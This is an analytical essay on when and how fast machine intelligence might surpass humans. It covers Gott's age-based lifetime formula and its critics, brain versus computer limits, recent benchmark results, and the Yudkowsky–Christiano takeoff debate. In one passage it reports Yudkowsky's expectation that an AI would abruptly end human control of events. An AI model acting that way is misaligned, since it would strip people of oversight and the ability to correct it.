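The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last without knowing its chance of ending in any given year. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing about the timing was special, so he reasoned that he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three times its present age remained. If he was at the end, only a third of its present age remained. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

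Gott called the assumption behind this the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who removed Earth from the centre of the universe: an observer's position, in time as in space, is probably not special. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) he used it to estimate how long humanity will last, this time with 95% confidence. An observer at a random moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of a thing's life. At the start of that stretch, one fortieth of its life has passed and 39 fortieths remain, and at the end the proportions are reversed. This gives

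age / 39 < remaining time < 39 × age, with 95% confidence.

The same reasoning gives a chance of 1 / (1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age, so it always has an even chance of doubling its age. The table applies the formula to three possible starting points. The range for *Homo sapiens* comes from Gott.

| What the clock measures | Age | 95% range for the remaining time | Chance of ending within 200 years |
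|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.1% |
| Farming | 10,000 years | 256 to 390,000 years | 2% |
| Electronic computing | 80 years | 2 to 3,100 years | 71% |

Updating the age of the species to 300,000 years, to match the Moroccan fossils, raises the first range to between 7,700 years and 11.7 million years. This change is small compared with the difference between the rows.

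In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) used different timescales for human spaceflight and the human species. Spaceflight was then 45 years old and had even odds of lasting another 45, so he warned that it might well end long before the species does, leaving people stranded on Earth. The forecasts for spaceflight and the species are compatible because people can survive after spaceflight ends.

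The evolutionary and technological timescales give contradictory estimates of when machines will match human intelligence. Human-level intelligence has existed for at least 200,000 years without a machine to equal it, and electronic computing has existed for 80 years without producing one. Both periods would end at the same moment if machines reached parity. Yet the chance of that happening within two centuries is 1 in 1,000 when estimated from the longer period and 71% when estimated from the shorter one. The Copernican principle gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

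The later starting point makes more sense for parity, because nobody in the Stone Age could have built a thinking machine, so 200,000 years without one are little evidence about the next 200. But that reason depends on knowing how such machines are made, and the formula was supposed to work without that knowledge. Someone who knew more might start the clock at the first large neural networks and get an even shorter estimate.

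### A case against long-lived machines

Gott also used his principle against the idea that machines will greatly extend humanity's future. Suppose a discovery this century guarantees our lineage, including its machines, another billion years. Almost all its intelligent observers would then live after the discovery, so a person alive now would be in a very unusual position. Gott asked anyone who believes in such a future, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" By his formula, a 200,000-year-old lineage has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting another billion years.

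This argument directly challenges Rees and Livio's fourth premise, but it requires machines to count as observers. Rees and Livio left open whether electronic minds would have any inner life. If they have none, nobody could have found themselves to be a machine, so it isn't surprising to find oneself human. Another reply is that a person is more likely to exist in a history with more observers, which offsets the improbability of being among the first.

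### Can age predict anything?

The physicist Carlton Caves wrote the fullest criticism of the formula, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He began with an excited atom that has a constant chance of decaying each minute. If it has already lasted 15 minutes, that does not change how much longer it is likely to last. Likewise, in the constant-chance model of parity, the median wait at 0.1% a year is 693 years whether people have gone without thinking machines for 80 years or 200,000.

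According to Caves, Gott answered that the formula is not meant for cases where the rate of decay is known. If the rate is unknown, age is evidence about it. Suppose something has either a 1% or a 0.001% chance of ending each year, and nobody knows which. If it has lasted 1,000 years, the 1% chance is almost ruled out, since only about one in 23,000 things with that chance would last so long. But Gott's reply works only if the rate stayed roughly the same, and the chance of building a thinking machine clearly changed between the Stone Age and the computer age.

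Caves's deeper objection is that Gott's formula leaves out what an observer already knows. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, agreed that a visitor who doesn't know when the Wall was built has a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, but that visitor can't make a forecast in years. Once visitors learn that the Wall is eight years old, they should start from what they already believed about how long such walls last and rule out only the lifetimes shorter than eight years. The result matches Gott's formula only if they already believed that the probability of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T². That assumption suits a thing with no identifiable timescale, but most things have one. For a woman on her 50th birthday, the formula gives even odds of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

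Caves turned this into a wager. From a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, he picked the six over ten years old. For each one he offered to bet $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By the formula, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by the middle of 2008. He replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the formula should work for a dog chosen at random. He expected it to succeed for at least 22 of the 24. Caves took this as a concession, because Gott's published forecasts are about particular things whose ages he knows.

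Gott offered his own tests. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in and around Broadway. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits. Of 313 world leaders then in power, the formula had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. But a prediction is easy to satisfy when its upper limit is about 1,500 times its lower limit. Caves pointed to the long runs that are quite likely under the formula. After the musical *Cats* had been open for 6,263 days, the formula gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed within a year.

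The constant-chance model and Gott's formula are two ends of a range, as Caves showed with a single equation. The chance that something of age t will last at least Y times as long again is

exp{ −(t/τ)^β × [(1 + Y)^β − 1] / β }.

Here τ is a typical timescale, and β determines how much a long past improves a thing's chance of lasting. At β = 1 the past has no effect and the yearly chance of ending is constant. As β approaches 0, the timescale drops out and the equation becomes Gott's formula. Caves applied the equation to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, with a timescale of 60 years. Its chance of lasting another 123 years is 13% at β = 1, 31% at β = 0.5 and 50% on Gott's formula. For another 492 years, the chances are 0.03%, 2.9% and 20%. The assumption about β matters more in longer forecasts, and the brief-phase claim is a forecast over billions of years.

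Some researchers still estimate lifetimes from age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) does this for detectable signs of alien technology. It uses Lindy's law, the observation that technologies and other things that don't wear out tend to have more life left the older they are. If the average remaining life is proportional to age, the probability of a total lifetime T must fall faster than 1/T². In Gott's formula it falls exactly as 1/T², so the average remaining life is infinite, even though a thing has only even odds of doubling its age.

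Gott accepted that better data can improve on an estimate based on age alone. In May 1993, when Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, he estimated how much longer Clinton would stay in office. Age alone gave a range of 3 to 4,953 days. Adding the constitutional rules and the records of earlier presidents narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton stayed another 2,795. Because no such records exist for intelligent species, Gott thought age was the best guide available for them. He cited an example from the philosophers Monton and Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers and finds beside each one a clock that shows how long it has been erupting. With no other information, it seems reasonable to expect a geyser that has erupted for ten years to outlast one that started ten minutes ago.

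People who want to know when machines will reach parity are better informed than the astronaut, because they can examine the machines and follow the research. Caves thought that a forecaster usually learns more from watching a process unfold than from knowing its age.

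## Why would intelligence go beyond the human level at all?

AI's progress may indicate when machines will match human intelligence, but Rees and Livio's forecast also depends on machines continuing to improve after that. If human intelligence were close to the highest level any mind can reach, machines might match people within a century and then stop improving, and the two would coexist as equals. Rees and Livio rule this out with their second premise, that chemistry and metabolism limit brains but not computers. They give no figures for those limits.

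### What holds a brain back

Most of the figures in the table come from a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The figure for the brain's power consumption is the usual textbook value.

| Limit | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of each element | about 200 firings a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
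| Signal speed | 120 metres a second or less | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | no fixed number |
| Largest volume with a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Power | about 20 watts | whatever its operators can supply |

The fourth row gives the largest size at which any two parts of a system can exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. For an electronic machine, this is a sphere about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. For a brain with signals travelling at top speed, the limit is about 80 times the volume of a human brain, so something other than signal delay must be keeping brains small. The obvious candidates are the skull, which has to fit through the birth canal, and the food supply. But many nerve fibres carry signals at a tenth of the top speed or less.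 At 12 metres a second, the limit is a sphere six centimetres across, which is smaller than a human brain, so distance already slows communication within real brains.

The human brain runs on 20 watts, about a fifth of what a resting body uses. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Machines get round the brain's energy limit by using far more energy, but the comparison also shows how little a brain needs.

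The ten-million-fold advantage in the first row comes from comparing unlike things. A neuron combines thousands of inputs each time it fires, while a processor does something much simpler in each cycle. Bostrom concluded only that whatever a person does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, and in 2014 Bostrom thought its total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers. Nobody knows how much computing power a mind requires. Kaj Sotala cites an estimate of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second for running a copy of a scanned human brain. Sotala points out that, whatever the requirement, a machine that reaches it can later move to better hardware, unlike a person.

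None of this proves that a bigger or faster mind would be a better one. Bostrom noted that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that this difference has had very large consequences. But sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours and have not developed technology. How a brain is organised clearly matters too, and the physical limits don't measure that.

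Speed and numbers are simpler ways to exceed human ability. A machine that thought as well as a good engineer, but 1,000 times as fast, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Its owners could also copy it as often as their hardware allowed, whereas a new human engineer takes two decades to raise and train. Bostrom suggested that a billion copies might pool their memories periodically, so that each knew everything the others had learned in the past hour. Even if no machine ever had a better idea than the best human could, many fast copies could still do far more than people can.

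### The least ability that would do

Bostrom had another reason for thinking that humans rank low among possible minds. In the same book, as quoted on organism.earth, he described us as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Suppose that starting a civilisation takes some minimum ability, and that a lineage's ability rises slowly over generations. The first species to reach the minimum can start building a civilisation, and because culture changes faster than genes, that civilisation will be well under way before evolution has made the species much cleverer.

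The longer such a species waits before it starts building, the further above the minimum it could be. *Homo sapiens* existed for about 290,000 years before farming. If people were already able enough at the beginning, their abilities had all that time to evolve further. On Perreault's fitted line for animals, a typical trait changes by about 22% over such a period. A change of that size would put people modestly above the minimum, but the line is based on body dimensions, and nobody knows how those relate to ability.

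It also depends on whether ability rose in small steps. If language came as one large jump, the first species to have it could have been far above the minimum.

Bostrom's argument that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation doesn't show that the maximum is far above it. But it does remove one reason for expecting a ceiling nearby, that humans are the cleverest animals so far. It would also be an odd coincidence if that minimum were the most that physics allows. And the brains of the most gifted mathematicians use the same 20 watts as everybody else's, so the average person isn't at the limit even for human brains.

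### A ceiling from natural selection

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Philosophy Now, 2024), James Miles described two ceilings on intelligence that would make the coincidence less odd. The first keeps most animals at a fairly low level. Clever animals are good at cheating one another, so species that depend on cooperation stay in small groups, where cheating is harder. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Humans passed this ceiling once they had language and shared ideas, which let thousands of strangers cooperate.

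Miles argued that that success creates a second ceiling, because once culture holds groups together, natural selection stops making people cleverer. He concluded that naturally evolved intelligence anywhere in the universe will stay at about the human average, however long it has had to evolve.

That conclusion is much too strong. Natural selection continues wherever people with some inherited trait leave more descendants than others, and culture can create new selection pressures. For example, after some peoples took up dairying, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among them. Dick states that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years. This fits Miles's account, but it would also fit a limit on skull size or energy.

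The second ceiling, if it exists, wouldn't limit machines, because it comes from a lack of reproductive advantage, and engineers select programs for performance. Miles treated human-level AI as possible and worried about what it would be like. His ceiling would support the brief-phase claim, because biological species everywhere would stall at about our level and only their technology could go further. The first ceiling might not apply to machines either. Bostrom expected identical programs with a common goal to avoid the coordination problems that trouble human groups, although this assumes that the copies do share a goal.

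### Would anyone go further?

Even if machines could become much more intelligent than humans, people might not choose to make them so. Dick's Intelligence Principle is meant to explain why it would happen. It holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved ..."

Dick supported the principle by pointing to competition. People and societies seek better education, information and technology because these give them an advantage. Among species, he argued, a larger brain allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominins, and the same will hold in cultural evolution. A society that can raise its intelligence will do so, he wrote, "or fail to do so at its own peril."

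Competition favours whatever gives an advantage, however, and intelligence often doesn't. Bacteria have competed for three billion years without evolving brains, and they are thriving. Dick's suggestion that a society which neglects intelligence might lose out to competitors such as AI is also partly circular, because somebody must have built the AI first. His reasoning works best for rival states or companies that each believe smarter machines will help them win. A few of these rivals are enough to keep the others building such machines. The reasoning works much less well for a world with a single authority, or for one in which the rivals come to think they could not keep the machines under control.

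Dick conceded that there was no accepted account of how culture evolves, and he doubted that anyone could predict the future of our own culture, let alone that of aliens. So he extrapolated current trends and added the most general ideas from evolution. He hoped that a Darwinian theory would one day explain why intelligence has survival value. He also acknowledged that futurists might underestimate moral resistance, since replacing the species is a far bigger matter than the abortion controversy in the United States. He expected such objections to weaken over the long term, but his reason was the Intelligence Principle, which is itself an assumption. That assumption is plausible for a competitive world over a few centuries, but much less secure as a law for every civilisation in the galaxy.

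### Is there a ladder to climb?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objected to the idea of a level of intelligence beyond the human one. He argued that intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking, and that minds can't be ranked from low to high. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is poor at most other things. Pocket calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI to branch into many kinds of mind, most of them unlike ours and none of them better at everything. He compared this with physical work, where machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

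*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares intelligence with playing centre field in baseball. The position takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than an amateur at all of them, so it makes sense to call the professional "better at centre field", and one mind can be smarter than another in the same way.

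This test is demanding, and it gets harder to pass as the number of skills grows. If two minds had unrelated strengths in ten skills, the chance that a particular one would win on all ten is one in 2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Design trade-offs apply most strictly on a fixed budget, which weakens another argument Kelly could make, that a machine built to do everything will do nothing especially well. A factory that needs both lifting and cutting buys two machines, and a data centre can run a different specialist program for every kind of problem, with another program to choose between them. A reader of the Princeton post raised the better objection that nobody has a list of measurable skills for intelligence, as everyone does for a centre fielder.

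Parity covers nearly all intellectual work, so it already allows for many kinds of ability. Kelly's objection implies that machines would reach it over a period instead of on a single date. The Princeton reply similarly holds that machines will pass people gradually, in more and more respects. A transition of several decades hardly matters to a claim about billions of years. Machines might not even need to pass people in every respect to displace them. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, strong superiority in one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, as modest leads in technology and planning have been for groups of humans.

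Kelly also asked what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence isn't us. Everything physical seems to be finite, so intelligence should be too. But a finite limit may still be a long way off, and chess shows that it sometimes is. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2851 as Garry Kasparov's peak on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and 3558 for the best program in July 2020. On this scale the weaker player's expected share of the points is

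1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)).

That is about 1.7% for a gap of 707 points. The figure is rough because the two ratings come from different lists, but a player many people regarded as the greatest ever was clearly far from the limit. Other tasks leave no room for improvement. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

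Kelly's last argument, about the rewards of being smarter, was against "thinkism", his name for the belief that progress is slow only for lack of intelligence. No one could find out how cells age by reading everything published and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check them against reality. Kelly argued that inventing a better mind would also take experiments, data, and trial and error.

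A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times as fast while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, a project that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments finishes only about twice as fast. A project that is 90% thinking finishes about ten times as fast, and one that is 99.9% thinking finishes about 500 times as fast.

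Bostrom saw the fraction quite differently from Kelly. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. Both could be right about different fields, since pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, while a trial of a drug against ageing is mostly waiting. The formula also assumes that a smarter researcher would run the same experiments, but such a researcher would choose more informative ones, run more of them side by side and drop the useless ones early, which would also shorten the waiting. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up discovery significantly, but denied that discovery would be instant.

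Chance also limits the rewards of intelligence. Nobody can beat a fair roulette wheel by being clever, and some discoveries depend on accidents.

Effort spent on intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential effort raises AI by only one level at a time. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an intelligence explosion. He also said in 2017 that he could find nothing in AI's performance that doubled at regular intervals, though the research group METR has since measured such doublings in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

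Slow experiments and diminishing returns are reasons to expect a long transition, but they don't suggest that machines will stop at the human level. If machine intelligence rose by a small amount each century after matching ours, it would still be far above ours after a million years, unless the gains shrank and it approached some limit.

### Crossing the human range

If the human level were a natural stopping point, we might expect AI to slow down or stall there. One way to check is to time how long AI took to go from beginner to expert at particular tasks. AI Impacts did this for chess, Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and ImageNet (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020), a collection of labelled photographs on which a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For the computer game StarCraft, AI Impacts gives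 a figure only up to high professional level.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years, ending in 2017 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These crossings took years or decades, so human performance covers a wide range. But Go programs kept improving for at least three years after they passed the best human players, and later ratings show that chess programs did too.

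Recent crossings have been much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the set between those dates and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the best AI solved two or three problems in 2025 and 42 in 2026, and removing seven problems can't account for that increase.

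ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday adaptability. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, according to the launch paper from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

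Astra scored 99.9% on a different setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. With the two settings turned on, an earlier OpenAI model solved all six levels. The standard score is the fair one to compare with the 0.5% from March, but a low score on the standard setup doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability.

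The fall from 49 years to a few months exaggerates how much AI has sped up, because the periods are counted from different starting points. The count for chess begins with some of the first programs that could play at all. The counts for the new benchmarks begin in 2025 and 2026, when AI could already do a great deal, and the benchmarks' designers deliberately picked problems just beyond its abilities. Computers have been proving theorems since 1956, and the crossing in mathematics took 70 years if counted from then. The same problem applies to AlphaZero's 24 hours of training. The two percentages also don't show a range of human ability as the chess ratings do, since a beginner would score nothing on Tier 4 and very few professional mathematicians would do much better.

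### From one task to nearly all of them

Machines can pass people at one task and still be far from parity, because parity depends on the tasks they master last. Scores in late 2026 were still very uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports November results for a test of business workflows, on which the best model scored 53.9% and Astra 41.4%. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the previous version's 27.6%, and Astra scored 29.8%. Percentages from different tests can't be compared directly, and without human scores it isn't clear how far below people these are. But a model that solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems was failing more than half of the business workflow test.

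The unevenness is worse in real jobs because they combine several tasks. If a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 35% of the time when nobody checks its work.

The definitions of human-level AI also measure different things. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, and a news report by EconoTimes (2026) noted that the ARC-AGI-3 scores did not settle whether Astra met it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick used a looser definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He gave Fable 5.2 a range of hard tasks. From a single instruction, it turned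 a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a games console and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and produced a newsletter on planned park and water projects from the public records of 201 local governments. Mollick concluded that it was "almost" there but still fell well behind people in important areas of many tasks.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* takes the opposite view, that AI became general when large language models could attempt any task someone described to them. On this view, all progress since then has been a matter of degree, and any later threshold is arbitrary. It also questions the comparison with one person. Most people can't draw a working bicycle from memory, and the achievements that make humans look intelligent are collective. That sets a second, much higher bar, because a machine could match any individual at nearly all intellectual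 work and still fall short of what eight billion people, with their libraries and laboratories, can do together.

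## Does the speed at which humans emerged tell us how fast machines would pass us?

Humans are the only species that has become far more intelligent than its closest relatives. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees 6 or 7 million years ago, which is about 1/600 of the history of life. Since then, humans have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still forage in forests. If a modest change in brain design had such large effects in so little evolutionary time, a modest change in the design of an AI system might do the same. Takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, could then be very fast.

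Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, is the best-known advocate of this argument, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is its best-known critic. When they debated takeoff in writing in 2021, Yudkowsky relied less on the dates than on what the human case implies about possible designs. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Nobody's distant ancestors lived by metallurgy or nuclear physics, so natural selection can't have shaped a separate ability for each. The brains that people now use to design reactors evolved for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting one another. A fairly small addition to an ape's brain must therefore have opened up many fields at once, and AI developers might come across a similar addition.

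Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact on the world. He expected the same of machines, so an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might achieve very little. His example was AlphaGo, which broke the trend in Go even though, in his view, it added little to earlier techniques. In 2014 Bostrom noted that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. But just before the match, forecasters on two public prediction sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Google and Facebook had also begun to invest heavily in Go, so a better design wasn't the only cause of the jump.

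Yudkowsky's argument suggests only that a sharp rise in ability is possible, and doesn't give takeoff a length in years. Suppose takeoff took up the same share of AI's history as the time since our split from chimpanzees takes up of life's. That share is one part in 600, or about six weeks of the roughly 70 years since AI research began. If we count from the first animals with brains, roughly 500 million years ago, instead of from the origin of life, the share is 1.3% and takeoff lasts 11 months. Using the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* instead of the time since the split shortens the two answers to two days and two weeks. Yudkowsky made no such conversion, and nothing in biology favours one of these periods over the others.

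### Two bursts of brain growth

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies of hominin skulls into one series of internal skull volumes, covering 233 specimens from the past 3.2 million years. On the best-fitting straight line, this volume nearly quadrupled, to about 1,400 cubic centimetres, at an average rate of 0.4 darwins.

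When Gingerich grouped the specimens into bins of 100,000 years, which is about as precisely as geologists can date them, he found two bursts of growth separated by a long stasis. The table includes the results for narrower and wider bins. In the table, "random" means a pattern that chance could produce.

| Years ago | 50,000-year bins | 100,000-year bins | 200,000-year bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | stasis | stasis | random |
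| 2.0 to 1.5 million | random | growth | growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | stasis | stasis | random |
| 0.7 million to 10,000 | random | growth | growth |

Gingerich found four phases whichever bins he used, but only the 100,000-year bins show both clear growth and clear stasis. The boundaries between phases are also unclear. The second burst may have begun as early as 1.1 million years ago, and the stasis before it may have lasted until 400,000 years ago. He found no simple explanation for the timing in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

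He also estimated that brain size changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the median of 814 rates from field studies of living populations. By this measure, human brains evolved no faster than traits typically do in the wild today.

A short calculation shows how little of the available speed the lineage used. Its total change was about 13.3 standard deviations. If every generation had moved 0.15 in the same direction, that would have taken

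13.3 / 0.152 ≈ 87 generations, or about 2,200 years.

The actual change took about 127,600 generations. The rate for a single generation is uncertain, because Gingerich had to extrapolate it from much longer intervals, and rates depend heavily on the interval's length. His estimate drops to 0.009 when he groups the specimens and to 0.003 when he also smooths the series. But even at those rates, steady growth would have taken only about 37,000 or 104,000 years. So for most of the 3.2 million years, larger brains must have had either no consistent advantage or drawbacks that offset their benefits. Hominins could also survive with small brains, as *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* did until quite recently.

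Nothing in the series coincides with the rise of civilisation. The second burst ended about 10,000 years ago, around the time farming began, and brains have shrunk slightly since. This fits equally well with Yudkowsky's view that a brain shaped for a few tasks turned out to work for many others, and with the view that brains mattered less than the knowledge people accumulated and passed on. The difference matters for AI because developers could suddenly stumble on a better design, while accumulating knowledge takes time.

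### What natural selection favoured

Christiano replies in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a chimpanzee isn't a slightly weaker version of a technological species. Natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees leave offspring, which overlaps only a little with what later made humans powerful, such as making tools, doing science and accumulating culture. So it shouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at technology. Richard Ngo quotes this reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

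Selection can also change direction when the environment changes, so an ability that brought no advantage for millions of years may suddenly become valuable and can then improve quickly. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, although groups of humans have gained enormously from it.

A runner who has never ridden a bicycle may become a good cyclist within weeks, because years of running have already strengthened her heart and lungs. Her cycling would improve suddenly even though her fitness had risen gradually. Similarly, Christiano thinks the emergence of humans looks abrupt because we are measuring an ability that natural selection had not been building up.

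AI developers have always selected for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise fairly smoothly, with each system somewhat better than the last. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended human control of events. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

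In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky called the reply an argument from ignorance. He said it gives a reason why AI might not repeat the human pattern, then assumes smooth progress by default, without deriving it from anything known about intelligence. He accepted that progress would look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. But he argued that natural selection, whatever it was favouring, produced a small change that opened up many fields, and that AI developers could find one too.

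Yudkowsky is right that small design changes could still produce large gains in ability, even if developers select for different things than evolution did. But that doesn't show that AI will improve suddenly. If developers keep testing for usefulness, they may find dozens of smaller improvements before the big one, which will then add less to what AI can already do.

### Would people overlook the same things?

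Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano needs both claims and they are independent, his reply has only a 15% chance of succeeding. Ngo stressed that the figures were very rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Even if Christiano's reply fails, that doesn't make the analogy to human evolution much stronger.

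On the first claim, Ngo asked why no other animal has anything close to human culture. Christiano's explanation, which Ngo thought the most likely at 45%, was that natural selection didn't directly favour the necessary skills. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and speakers may lie. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and it evolved in many species, probably by starting among relatives. If early forms of culture would have been so useful to chimpanzees, it's odd that those forms didn't also start among relatives.

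Ngo gave 40% to another explanation, that culture isn't worth much until a species is already clever. He supported it with research on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected length of the chain from one learner to the next is

1 / (1 − p).

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts 10 steps, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A slow improvement in accuracy can therefore produce a steep rise in how much a group remembers. That would make the leap a feature of intelligence itself, so AI might go through one as well. But the calculation covers only one skill. Some skills are much harder to copy than others, so a species that slowly gets better at copying would acquire them one after another, and its total knowledge would rise less steeply than the length of any single chain. The remaining 15% went to the possibility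 that cultural skills are too complex for an animal without strong abilities of other kinds.

Ngo also suggested a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting them to advance about as abruptly. Their disagreement over human evolution is largely about what this experiment would show, and nobody can run it.

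The second claim depends on evidence about AI researchers rather than apes. Ngo pointed out that researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Most of the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers neglect an idea for years while computing power keeps growing, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Researchers could also easily miss an improvement that depends on the details of a neural network, because a training procedure, not a researcher, sets those details by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

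Training can also reward something other than what developers want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it picked up other abilities, much as our ancestors' brains picked up the capacity for physics. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* treats this as a serious gap in Christiano's argument, because nobody has a direct measure of intelligence and developers have always relied on narrow substitutes. Companies now also train models directly on programming and mathematics, where they can check the answers automatically. That is closer to what Christiano described, but much of the work people want from AI is harder to check.

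Christiano's side has two good answers. First, AI Impacts studied the histories of other technologies and found few sudden jumps in the measures that mattered, even though the developers of those technologies must have overlooked good ideas too. Second, people can make up for what an AI system lacks. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive by itself, whereas a program that writes good code but can't plan a project is already useful to somebody who can. The usefulness of AI may therefore rise smoothly even if some of its abilities arrive suddenly.

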